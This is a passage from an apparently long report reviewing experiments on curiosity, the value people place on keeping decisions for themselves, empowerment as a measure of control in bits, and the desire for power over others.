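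| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Monkeys looking for good signs

*Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) describes an experiment in which two rhesus macaques could look for information about whether a reward was coming. Each trial began with a pattern that showed whether the chance of a reward was 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Three white shapes then appeared for two seconds, one of them hiding a second pattern that showed for certain whether the reward was coming. A monkey could uncover a shape by holding its gaze on it for 0.3 seconds. Looking was optional and had no effect on the reward.

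The monkeys searched most after the 50 per cent pattern, somewhat less after the 100 per cent pattern, and far less after the 0 per cent pattern. Wanting only to remove uncertainty would not explain why they searched after the 100 and 0 per cent patterns, and liking only good signs would not explain why they searched more after 50 per cent than after 100. One monkey uncovered nothing on 8.6 per cent of trials after the 50 per cent pattern and 12.0 per cent after the 100 per cent pattern. The other was much less keen to search, and uncovered nothing on 56.5 and 63.0 per cent of trials. Daddaoua and colleagues could reproduce this behaviour in simulations only by including both motives.

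The monkeys had the same training with the 0 per cent pattern as with the 100 per cent pattern, but they showed much less interest in checking it. So distrust may not explain why they checked the 100 per cent pattern. They also licked in anticipation of the reward whether or not they had found the second pattern, so they don't seem to have thought they needed to find it.

Wanting to see a sign that gives no new information is hardly curiosity. It is more like rereading an acceptance letter, and the bookkeeper may be doing something similar when she looks up a balance she already knows. The extra searching when the odds are even does look like curiosity, but savouring would explain it just as well as a dislike of uncertainty would.

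### Good news and bad news

In one experiment, 257 people each played two lotteries at once and got the prizes from both, but could look at only one. In some versions, one lottery's prizes had a variance of 3,200 and the other's 800. The draws were independent, so the variance of the total was 4,000. Looking at the more variable prize reduced this to 800, while looking at the other reduced it only to 3,200. Someone who only wanted to be less uncertain about their winnings should therefore always have looked at the more variable lottery, whatever its average prize.

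Most people favoured the more variable lottery, and most also favoured the one with the larger average prize. About half clearly did both, 17 per cent responded only to variability, and 18 per cent only to the average prize. When the lotteries involved losses, people tended to look at the one with the smaller loss, though less consistently.

Calling this savouring is a stretch. Only one round in each block of 90 counted towards people's pay, at 500 points to the dollar, so a 240-point prize was worth about half a cent on average. Perhaps people just liked looking at good results, as the monkeys did.

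*Curiosity or savouring?* (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly what people want to know about losses. Participants saw a vase of 20 red and blue marbles and learned how much money each colour would win or lose them. They then rated from 1 to 4 how curious they were about which marble the computer would draw. Across three experiments with 100 people in total, average ratings were 2.7 to 3.0 for gains and 2.3 to 2.5 for losses.

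So people were less curious about bad news. But greater uncertainty, measured as variance, made them more curious about losses as well as gains. The savouring formula predicts that greater uncertainty should make people less curious about losses. The distaste for bad news seems to lower curiosity without reversing the desire to resolve uncertainty. In a fourth experiment, people could see a result only if they waited an extra three to six seconds, which they did on 45 per cent of rounds. They were more willing to wait when a gain was larger and less willing when a loss was larger.

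*A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* suggests that a drug can change one of these motives without removing the other. Participants who took a placebo sought information about gains more than about losses. Those who took L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, sought both about equally, because the drug increased their interest in possible losses without changing their interest in possible gains.

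### Paying not to know

Some people avoid information. According to van Lieshout and colleagues, earlier research found that people will pay to avoid learning bad news, and that many would rather not hear medical results that might be bad.

A pure desire for knowledge can't explain why someone would pay to avoid learning a result. Learning a result never increases uncertainty, so at worst it is worthless to someone who cares only about reducing uncertainty. That person might refuse to pay for a result, but would never pay to avoid one.

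Dread can make a person better off not knowing. Suppose a man has a 10 per cent chance of carrying an untreatable inherited disease, and would suffer 100 units of dread if he were sure he had it. Under the squared formula, he suffers 0.1² × 100, or 1 unit, if he doesn't know. If he takes a test, he has a 10 per cent chance of suffering 100 units, which averages 10. The test raises his expected dread by 9 units, so he should avoid it unless knowing has some other benefit, such as helping him plan.

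This result depends on the shape of the formula. If dread instead rises steeply at low probabilities and then levels off, so that a chance p of the disease causes √p × 100 units of dread, the man would feel about 32 units without the test and should want to take it. Some people seem to find waiting worse than knowing. *When knowledge hurts* reports that people will accept pain to get information they can't use, and lists relief from anxiety as one proposed reason. But a theory that can explain both seeking and avoiding bad news is hard to refute unless researchers measure dread separately.

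People who avoid information may also still want to know, but dread the answer more. They may have practical reasons too, as a diagnosis might make insurance more expensive or mean having to tell their children. And when people can influence what they win or lose, they explore more when facing losses than gains, according to research that van Lieshout and colleagues cite.

### A shared code for information and reward

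People who pay for information must compare its value with that of money. Kobayashi and Hsu (2019), in *Common neural code for reward and information value*, scanned people's brains while they decided whether to buy information about a gamble. This information was useful, unlike that in the experiments above, because participants could change their minds about the gamble after receiving it.

Suppose the gamble is to win $9 or lose $6 at even odds. It is worth $1.50 on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings should accept it. If she could learn the result first, she would accept only when she was going to win, and would make $4.50 on average. The information is therefore worth $3. A hint that is right five times in six is worth $1.75, and one that is right two times in three is worth 50 cents.

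Participants bought information more often when it was more useful, but they bought too much of it when the gamble was attractive. Adding a term for anticipation helped the researchers' model explain these extra purchases, while adding a bonus for reducing entropy didn't.

Kobayashi and Hsu then trained a program to use activity in the striatum, the region that responded to money, food and erotic pictures in earlier studies, to estimate how much a participant valued a gamble. The program could also estimate how much the participant valued information, even after the researchers controlled for the value of the gamble. A program trained on the value of information could also estimate the value of gambles, from either the striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, another region involved in valuation.

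This is good evidence that useful information and money share a code in these regions, but little evidence that people want knowledge for its own sake, since someone who wanted information only for the money it would bring should show the same overlap. Different cells in the same region could also represent the two values, as with money and food, and recordings from monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex did find separate codes. Kobayashi and Hsu suggest that several processes contribute to the value of information, and that it joins other values in the striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

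Even if the brain uses a single code, curiosity and the desire for money could still be separate desires. A shop prices bread and shoes in the same currency, but people want them for different reasons.

Brain recordings have also not settled whether people value useless information in itself or because it lets them savour what is coming. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports scalp recordings of electrical activity that fit both explanations. It considers a savouring model by Iigaya and colleagues, in which surprising news intensifies the pleasure or dread of waiting.

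### Neither too easy nor too hard

Lotteries can't show whether people enjoy learning, because a lottery offers nothing to get better at. Some evidence comes from what infants look at. They pay most attention to sequences of events that are moderately surprising. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, so an event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. Entropy is the average surprise.

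*Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2022) found the same in five rhesus macaques. The monkeys watched shapes pop out of three boxes on a screen, and got water at regular intervals wherever they looked. They were more likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising.

Monkeys will also act to bring about moderately uncertain events. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques buttons that made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge, with no food or drink as a reward. One button made the puppet appear in nearly the same place each time, another in moderately variable places, and the third in random places. The monkeys' preference for the moderate button was higher than in sessions without the puppet, by 9.6 percentage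 points when the alternative was the predictable button and 13.5 points when it was the random one. Only eight monkeys in the first comparison and five in the second played enough to be included.

A liking for moderate surprise fits the progress account, but an animal could have it without caring about progress. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) measured progress directly. Its 382 adult participants guessed which foods monsters from four families liked. In three families the answer depended on the monsters' appearance, by rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth it was random. After practising with each family, participants chose which one to play on each of 250 rounds. They were paid a flat $1, and only about half had been told to learn as much as they could for a test.

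Ten and colleagues represented the appeal of each family as

U = w₁C + w₂LP

where C is a person's success over the last 15 guesses with that family, LP is the change in success between the first and second parts of that stretch, and the weights w₁ and w₂ vary from person to person. This formula predicted choices better than either term alone for over 70 per cent of people, whether or not they expected a test. Those whose choices mainly followed progress were less drawn to the random family than those who mainly sought difficulty. Of the progress-followers, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of the difficulty-seekers.

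The average weight on progress was close to zero, so these results don't show that people in general seek progress. The weights also varied widely, so some people must have preferred families where they were not improving. People expecting a test spent 37 per cent of their rounds on the random family, more than on any other. They may have believed that it had a pattern they hadn't yet found, since a learner can't easily tell an impossible task from a hard one.

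Other experiments support a role for learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that adults exploring freely were more likely to stay where they were when they were learning faster. When they moved on, both novelty and the progress they expected to make influenced where they went. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that both factors also guided the choices of 102 four-year-olds in a touchscreen game.

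Researchers still disagree about the formula for learning progress. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the size of a change in performance should count whether performance is rising or falling. Someone who suddenly starts predicting badly may have a lot to learn, because something may have changed, but C₂ − C₁ would be negative and steer them away. According to the paper, new experiments are needed to distinguish the versions of the formula.

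### One desire or several?

Curiosity is probably several desires. People's interest in uncertain results and their preference for good news vary independently, and some people show one without the other. A single, more complicated formula might still fit all these findings, and Daddaoua and colleagues accept that they can't rule one out for their monkeys. But it would need separate terms for uncertainty, good news and progress, so calling it one desire would be little more than a choice of words.

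Not all of these desires are for knowledge itself. False good news would satisfy someone who only wants a pleasant expectation to savour, as long as she believed it. False news could also satisfy someone who only wants to stop wondering. The desire to make progress in learning is different, because progress requires predictions that turn out to be right. In practice, all of these motives lead people to sources they trust, since nobody can be reassured by news they know to be false.

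The best evidence for a desire to know therefore comes from cases where people have nothing pleasant to look forward to or where only true beliefs suffice. People were more curious about losses when the losses were more uncertain, and nearly 30 per cent of the participants who had no test to prepare for still mastered every learnable family of monsters.

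## Keeping a choice for oneself, even at a cost

Knowledge is most useful to people who are free to act on it. Some people also seem to want to act for themselves, even if that doesn't get them a better result. Suppose an adviser offers to move the bookkeeper's savings to the best account every year for free, and she says she would rather do it herself. She is keeping a *decision right*, the authority to make a choice oneself.

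Her refusal is poor evidence that she wants the right to decide for its own sake. She may think she is better at picking accounts, suspect that the adviser earns a commission, or dislike the risk of not knowing what the adviser would do. In all these cases she would be keeping control to protect her money. To find out whether she values control beyond that, an experimenter has to allow for her beliefs about the adviser, her attitude to risk and her concern for what the adviser gets, none of which can be observed directly.

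### Putting a price on a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to do this. An earlier version of the paper, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), describes the procedure in detail. Participants in Zurich, mostly students, played a game in pairs. One player, the principal, started with the right to run a project and could keep it or hand it to the other player, the agent. Whoever ran the project made two decisions:

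- They chose between version P of the project, which paid the principal more, and version A, which paid the agent more.
- They chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. An effort of E cost them 0.01 × E² points, and the other player paid nothing.

In one of the ten games, a success with version P paid the principal 220 points and the agent 190, and a success with version A paid the reverse. A failure paid each of them 100.

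The principal named the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, without knowing what effort he had chosen. If his effort was at least that high, he ran the project, and otherwise she did. She might hand the project to someone who would hardly try if she set the minimum too low, or keep a project she would have been better off handing over if she set it too high. So her best minimum, whatever she expected the agent to do, was the effort at which she would be indifferent between keeping the project and delegating it.

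Suppose a principal cares only about her average winnings. If she runs the project herself, her best effort is 60, which costs 36 points. She then gets 184 points after a success and 64 after a failure, or 136 on average. If the agent runs it, he will presumably choose version A, so she gets 190 or 100 and pays nothing for effort. An agent's effort of 40 would also give her 136 on average, so she should set the minimum at 40.

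Now suppose she sets it at 60 instead. By doing so, she treats these two outcomes as equally good:

| | Chance of success | Principal gets (success / failure) | Agent gets (success / failure) | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the project | 60% | 184 / 64 | 190 / 100 | 136 |
| The agent runs it with an effort of 60 | 60% | 190 / 100 | 184 / 64 | 154 |

Delegating would pay her more whether the project succeeded or failed. If she keeps the project because she likes being in charge, she values being in charge at 18 points. But she may keep it out of generosity, since the agent does better when he doesn't have to pay for the effort. With other choices, she might prefer one option because it is less risky.

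Bartling and colleagues therefore had each principal value both options again, this time as lotteries with no mention of the game. For each lottery, she stated her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would take instead of playing it. Each lottery also determined another participant's winnings, just as the project had determined the agent's. She saw 20 lotteries in random order, two from each game, and nobody told her that they came from her own decisions.

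If generosity or a dislike of risk had led her to set the minimum at 60, it should also lead her to value the two lotteries equally. Suppose she instead says that the first is worth 130 points and the second 150. The difference must then come from something in the game that the lotteries leave out, and the obvious candidate is the right to decide:

value of the decision right = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery

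On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more than the control lotteries. A large majority put a positive value on the decision right, and the result held across all ten games. They valued it more when more money was at stake.

Players also valued control more when their interests were more closely aligned with the other player's. The researchers had expected conflict to make control more attractive, since some political scientists define power as getting one's way against someone who wants something different.

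A rule of thumb might explain part of this. Someone who would make an effort of 60 herself may demand 60 from the agent because it seems fair, without caring who is in charge. In the games with no conflict of interest, the principal's best effort was 80 but her best minimum was only 40. Demanding as much as she would do herself would make control look especially valuable in those games, which fits what Bartling and colleagues found. But in four of the games the best effort and the best minimum were the same, so the rule should have had almost no effect, and people still valued deciding for themselves.

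Participants also got no feedback until the end of the session. If they kept control out of habit, because it had usually worked well for them, they had no chance to learn that it was costing them money.

### Betting on oneself

Researchers can also account for self-confidence by asking people how confident they are. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly.

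An earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the procedure. Participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. They later chose between pairs of bets, each paying $20 for a correct answer, and could see their estimates but not the questions. A participant who gave herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner 65 per cent could expect $12 from betting on herself and $13 from betting on her partner. If she bet on herself anyway, she gave up an expected dollar by her own estimate, so overconfidence couldn't explain her choice.

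Someone who followed these estimates would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but participants did so 64.9 per cent of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets, or roughly $0.62 to $1.19. Participants differed widely. In the 2012 version, the most common amount was zero, more than a quarter of participants would give up some money to bet on themselves, and some would pay to avoid depending on themselves.

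People know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so they might bet on themselves because they dislike not knowing the odds. To test this, Owens and colleagues showed some participants their partner's own estimate, his score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. The premium hardly changed with this extra information.

This experiment involved an unusual kind of control, though, because betting on a partner didn't take any decision away from participants. They answered the same quiz questions whichever bets they chose. They may have been paying for the chance to earn the money through their own efforts, just as many people would rather win a race than a bet on somebody else.

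### Power, independence and self-reliance

A principal who keeps a project avoids depending on another person's decision, affects what another person earns, and gets to carry out her own plan. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested which of these three things people value. They repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of opponent, and analysed the choices of 274 principals.

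Some principals played against a human agent, as before. Others played against a computer program, with no other person involved. In a third version, a program made the decisions but a human received the agent's earnings. A principal who kept control in this version still decided what another person earned, but she wasn't avoiding another person's decision.

The value people place on deciding when only a program is involved measures self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. Adding a human who receives the earnings shows the effect of power over another person. Letting that human make the decisions shows the effect of wanting independence.

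| Average value, in points | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The right to decide had a positive value in every version and both countries, and 89 per cent of principals valued the delegation lotteries more on average.

These results suggest that people can want control even when there is no one to dominate or escape from. But "self-reliance" here covers whatever value of control remains when no other person is involved. If the method overstates that value, for instance because principals demand as much effort from the program as they would make themselves, the error would count as self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues did check several other explanations, including a dislike of leaving things to chance, and found that they didn't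 account for the results.

Each version had only 41 to 58 principals per country, so the experiment could have missed a modest desire for power or independence. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) used a different design and found that people did value independence, but also found no sign that they valued power. Outside the laboratory, where power over others can bring status and recognition, people might want it more.

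### Deciding in pairs

If the control premium is partly a mistake, talking it over with someone might reduce it. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and 30 teams of two, who had to agree on every decision and could discuss it in an online chat. On average, discussion made no difference. Individuals valued the delegation lotteries 17.0 per cent more than the control lotteries, almost exactly the original result, and teams valued them 17.6 per cent more.

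The premium varied a great deal between teams, however. In 21 teams, both members later said they had neither felt excluded nor given up during the discussions. These teams had a premium of only 8.6 per cent, and it wasn't significantly different from zero in four of the ten games. In the other nine teams, at least one member had felt excluded or given up, and the premium was 38.7 per cent.

A good discussion may help people notice that keeping the project is costing them money. In the overearning experiments, prompting people to think had a similar effect when they were earning jokes. But Buffat and colleagues sorted the teams by how they got on, rather than assigning them to get on well or badly, so the link could also arise because people who care a lot about control are harder to work with. Teams that barely talked may also have given inconsistent answers, and nine teams are too few to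 say much about why their premium was so high.

### Two options of equal value

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, ran an experiment that involved no project or effort. They first looked for two lotteries that a person liked equally, then asked how much the person would pay to choose between them.

The first lottery offered a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. The second offered even odds of 600 points or a larger prize. Over ten rounds, a computer program varied the larger prize to find the amount that made the two lotteries equally attractive to each participant. That amount would be 2,100 points for someone who cares only about average winnings, because both lotteries would then average 1,350.

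The participant then decided whether to choose between these two lotteries herself or let another participant choose. The price of choosing varied from round to round, and in some rounds she was paid to choose. The other participant got the same fee whatever happened, so he had no reason to choose badly. If she really liked the lotteries equally, all she could gain by choosing was making the decision herself.

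Among 1,422 people recruited online, 53.8 per cent were willing to pay to choose, 19.1 per cent put no value on choosing, and 27.1 per cent were willing to pay to let the other person choose. The average price was 67 points, and the researchers estimate that choosing was worth 5.2 per cent of what people got from the lotteries. A laboratory version with students and higher stakes gave similar results.

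The program could only estimate when someone was indifferent, so a participant might still have slightly preferred one lottery, which would give her an ordinary reason to choose for herself. Such errors don't seem to explain much, because people whose earlier choices were highly consistent, and whose point of indifference was therefore clear, still valued choosing at 5.3 per cent.

This is probably better evidence of a desire to choose than the delegation experiments, because the set-up is simpler and leaves less room for error. But it suggests a weaker desire. The median participant would pay only 12 points, less than 1 per cent of the lottery's average payout, and a minority who cared a lot pulled up the average.

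When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average price fell by half, though 46.7 per cent would still pay. So people were paying partly to stop somebody else from choosing for them. But in France and Japan, replacing the human agent with a program hadn't clearly reduced the value of deciding. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

Freundt and colleagues also found that what people would pay was unrelated to their answers on established questionnaires about how much freedom and control they felt they had. That isn't necessarily a problem for the experiment, since someone who feels he has very little control over his life, such as a prisoner, may badly want more.

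### Measuring control in bits

The experiments measure how much people value a decision, but not how much control it gives them. Choosing a career, for example, gives a person far more control over her life than choosing between two similar lotteries. In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a general measure of control called *empowerment*. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next.

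Let A be the action a person takes and S the state of the world that follows. The *mutual information* between them is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the state, and H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the largest value that I(A; S) can take across all ways of choosing between the available actions. The formula uses the largest value because it is meant to capture what someone could do, including options she never takes, such as leaving by the back door when she always uses the front.

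A person is in a cell with four exits, each leading to a different room. If she chooses an exit at random, she is equally likely to end up in any room, so H(S) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Her exit determines which room she ends up in, so H(S | A) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. No other way of choosing makes it larger, because the entropy of four outcomes can't exceed 2 bits, so the cell's empowerment is 2 bits. A cell with two such exits has an empowerment of log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

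| Cell | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four exits to four different rooms | 2 bits |
| Two exits to two different rooms | 1 bit |
| Two exits, each leading to the wrong room 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Four exits to the same corridor | 0 bits |
| Four exits, each leading to a room picked at random | 0 bits |

The third cell has less than 1 bit because knowing the exit still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 90/10 gamble. In the last two cells, none of the occupant's four possible actions affects where she ends up.

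Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the rooms are pleasant. Four exits to four different dungeons give 2 bits of empowerment, as do four exits to four different palaces. Someone who wants empowerment for its own sake therefore wants to be able to bring about different outcomes, whatever she thinks of them. The same desire might help explain why people seek status, since someone others defer to can usually bring about more outcomes.

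Empowerment doesn't fully explain the lottery experiment, though. Choosing between two lotteries gives a person 1 bit of control over which one she plays. Leaving the choice to a stranger or a coin gives her none. If people cared only about empowerment, they would have paid the same to avoid either, but they paid about twice as much to avoid the stranger.

Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for this desire in the choices of 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements, including water and fire, and combine them to make new objects, which they can combine in turn. The game has 720 objects. An object that combines with many others is more empowering because it lets the player make more things.

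Brändle and colleagues found that players favoured combinations likely to produce objects they could use to make still more objects, rather than considering only whether their next attempt would succeed. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, so players were evidently using what they knew about the world to guess which objects would be useful. Someone who has never played can still guess that more things can be made with metal than with a sandwich.

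This is good evidence that people look for things that increase their options even when nobody pays them to, but weaker evidence that they want options for their own sake. The goal of the game is to discover objects, and a versatile object leads to more discoveries later, so a player who cared only about her final total would also favour it. Telling players that they had one move left could separate the two motives, because a player who wanted only discoveries would then have no reason to prefer a versatile object.

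### Looking capable and having too many options

People may keep decisions for themselves because deciding is a sign of competence. A manager who delegates everything may look as if she can't do her job, and she may come to feel that she can't. This could well explain some of the quiz results, because betting on a partner meant admitting that he was more likely to know the answer.

Competence seems less relevant to choosing between two equally good lotteries, especially when the participants are anonymous. Nobody told them that the lotteries were supposed to be equal, so some may have thought they were showing good judgement. But people paid twice as much to avoid a stranger's choice as to avoid a coin toss, which would be odd if competence were the main motive, because choosing for oneself takes the same skill in both cases.

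Another objection is that people often seem to want fewer choices. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams were much less likely to buy jam than shoppers who stopped at a display of six. If the jams are all different, the larger display offers 2 bits more empowerment (4.58 against 2.58), so anyone who wanted only empowerment should have preferred it.

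However, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found that the average effect of having more options was close to zero. Large selections put people off in some situations and attract them in others. Comparing 24 jams also takes time and effort, so a shopper may like having the options but not think they are worth the trouble. And someone who finds 24 jams overwhelming may still object if the shopkeeper picks one for her.

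The lottery experiment gives better evidence that some people dislike choosing. More than a quarter of participants would pay to avoid choosing between just two options, perhaps because they didn't want to blame themselves for a bad result. The desire for control is therefore far from universal, at least when the decision is this trivial.

People's views about freedom in general are more uniform. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options available to other people. An overwhelming majority gave answers implying that freedom is valuable in itself. Most judged how much freedom a set gave by how many options it contained, but they disagreed much more about which sets would make people better off. However, the respondents weren't choosing for themselves and didn't have to give up anything for more options.

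## Wanting power over other people

When the bookkeeper picks her own savings account, she controls an outcome of her own. If she were also treasurer of a bowls club and set the groundsman's Christmas bonus, she would control an outcome of his. The two kinds of control tend to come together, because a job with authority over other people usually frees its holder from some of theirs. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, distinguish three things that a business owner has: power over what her employees get, control over what she gets herself, and autonomy, which means that nobody interferes in her affairs. (Someone whose income depends on a lottery draw has autonomy but no control.)

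In the French and Japanese experiments, people valued decision rights mainly out of self-reliance, so wanting to keep those rights is weak evidence of wanting power over others. Researchers have looked for a desire for power over others more directly, psychologists by analyzing the stories people make up and economists by measuring how much people will pay for such power.

### Stories about a ship's captain

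The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter thought people's fantasies would reveal their motives better than their descriptions of themselves. They showed people ambiguous pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to another man, and asked for a short story about each. A scorer then looked for signs of a concern with having an impact on others. A story scored if a character threatened someone, tried to persuade or impress people, gave help that nobody asked for, or worried about his reputation. "The captain talks the passenger out of going home" would score, while "the captain says the ship leaves at noon" would not.

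To decide which themes to count, Winter showed business students a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration, which he expected to arouse thoughts of power. He then looked for themes that these students used more often than students who had watched a neutral film.

Trained scorers usually reach at least 85 per cent agreement, but a person's scores are less consistent from one test to the next. When Winter and Abigail Stewart had people take the test twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.3 if they asked for new stories the second time, and at about 0.6 if they let people repeat themselves. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from people trying not to write the same story again.

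The scores predict some behaviour, though usually not strongly. High scorers are more likely to hold office in student societies and to go into teaching, management and other jobs that involve directing people. High-scoring men also tend to drink more and get into more fights. In a study of managers at the telephone company AT&T, McClelland and Richard Boyatzis found that a strong need for power, combined with self-restraint and less concern for being liked, predicted promotion over the next 16 years, at least for managers in non-technical jobs.

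The story scores hardly predict what people say about themselves. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) combined studies that used both stories and questionnaires, and found that the two measures of the desire for power had an average correlation of about 0.04. Unreliable scores can't explain a correlation that low. If the stories had a reliability of 0.3 and the questionnaire 0.85, two measures of the same desire would still correlate at √(0.3 × 0.85), or about 0.5.

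McClelland's explanation was that people have two sets of motives. He thought the stories reflect what a person enjoys, which forms early in life and largely without words, while a questionnaire reflects how she sees herself. If so, the stories should predict what people tend to do over the years, and the questionnaire should predict what they choose when asked. A simpler explanation is that few people will admit to wanting power. The stories may also partly measure something else, such as a taste for drama.

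The test has a more basic weakness for this report's question. The scores measure how much someone thinks about power, not whether she wants it for its own sake, and she may think about it constantly because of what it brings. Some of the themes, such as reputation, concern status rather than power.

### Holding on to authority

Economic experiments can control what people gain from power. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had a principal and an agent each put effort into finding out which projects paid well. The principal started with the authority to choose the project and could give it to the agent. Principals often kept it even when they would have earned more by giving it up.

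This may have had little to do with power over the agent, because a principal who gave up authority also let someone else decide her own earnings. In a lecture on an early version of the work, Fehr (2010) reported that more loss-averse people held on to authority more, so some principals may simply have disliked giving up something they already had. A substantial minority of subordinates made no effort, although effort would have earned them more, which suggests that people dislike being under someone else's authority.

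### Buying the right to set a stranger's pay

Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game in which a player could gain nothing from having power over another person except the power itself. The players were 288 students at Pennsylvania State University. In each round, player A could accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for player B, or she could pay to set B's earnings at any amount from $0 to $16.30. The price varied between 25 cents and $2, except in one round where setting B's earnings was free and another where A received 25 cents for doing it. B never learned what A had done, and A never learned who B was, so A couldn't expect thanks or revenge. These figures come from the 2019 version of their paper.

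About 64 per cent of the students paid at least once. But many of them may have paid because they wanted B to have more money, and that is generosity rather than a taste for power. The second part of the game separates the two motives. Suppose A paid $1 and gave B $5. She later had to choose between two fixed results:

- $11.30 for herself and $5 for B, as before
- $12.30 for each of them

If she had paid because she wanted B to end up with $5, she should choose the first result again. If she had paid for the power to set the amount, she should take the extra dollar, because that power was no longer on offer.

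Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 students whose answers implied a clear maximum price in both parts. Of these, 27.5 per cent would pay for power but not for the result. They would pay $1.08 on average, or roughly 9 per cent of their earnings. Another 4.5 per cent would pay for the result but paid more when power came with it, so about a third of the students had some taste for power. Nearly half (47.8 per cent) paid nothing in either part.

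These students didn't seem to want anything in particular for B. They gave him anything from nothing to the maximum of $16.30, and the same student often gave different amounts in different rounds. On average they gave B $9.91, which is less than he would have got if they had kept their money and not interfered. The students who cared about the result almost always gave B the maximum.

Shame is another possible reason why students changed their minds in the second part. In the first part, a player decided whether to pay before she entered an amount. In the second, she saw her earlier choice beside an equal split. Students did drop their choices much more often when they had left B with less than themselves (72 per cent of the time) than when they had given B more than it cost them (23 per cent). But everybody then played the first part again, and 82 per cent of those who had paid only for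 power still did so. Students who regretted paying should have stopped. The repeat also makes curiosity and boredom less likely explanations.

Three further versions of the game, with different students, changed what the money bought.

| What A could buy | Share paying only for power | Average maximum price |
|---|---|---|
| Setting B's pay, up to $16.30 | 27.5% | $1.08 |
| Setting B's pay, up to $12.30 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
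| Setting a charity's payment, up to $16.30 | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| Having a computer pick B's pay at random | 2.1% | $0.75 |

The average prices in the last two rows mean very little because they come from two people and one person. The low shares are more informative, since they show that hardly anyone paid to affect B's earnings without deciding them. This may be why experiments where people could only change the odds of another person's success found no desire for power.

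Empowerment, the measure of control in bits, doesn't fit these results well. Setting an amount up to $16.30 in steps of 5 cents allows 327 outcomes, or about 8.4 bits, whether the money goes to a student or a charity, yet the desire almost vanished with the charity. Perhaps people want power only over someone who can feel its effects. But the charity version isn't a clean test, because a player who set the payment low would have been taking money from a good cause, and guilt may have put some people off. Lowering the limit to $12.30 still left 7.9 bits, but the average price fell by nearly half. The lower limit took away the chance to be generous, so that chance may be part of power's appeal.

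### A larger test in six countries

A few hundred American students are a narrow sample. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They used the same method as the lottery experiment in the previous section, but the two equally attractive options affected only other people's money.

Each participant compared two ways of giving points to a pair of strangers. One option gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that a program raised or lowered until the participant had no preference between the options. She might, for example, like 3,000 and 1,400 as much as 2,000 each. She then saw the same two options for a new pair of strangers, and could pay to make the choice herself or leave it to another participant. Her own earnings didn't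 depend on which option the strangers got.

Of the 1,514 people for whom the program could find such a point, 41.4 per cent would pay to choose, 39.8 per cent put no value on choosing, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid it. Those who wanted to choose would give up an average of 8.2 per cent of their 2,000 points. This was worth only about 14 pence, though the percentage is similar to the price in the Power Game. Limiting the sample to people whose earlier answers were perfectly consistent hardly changed the results.

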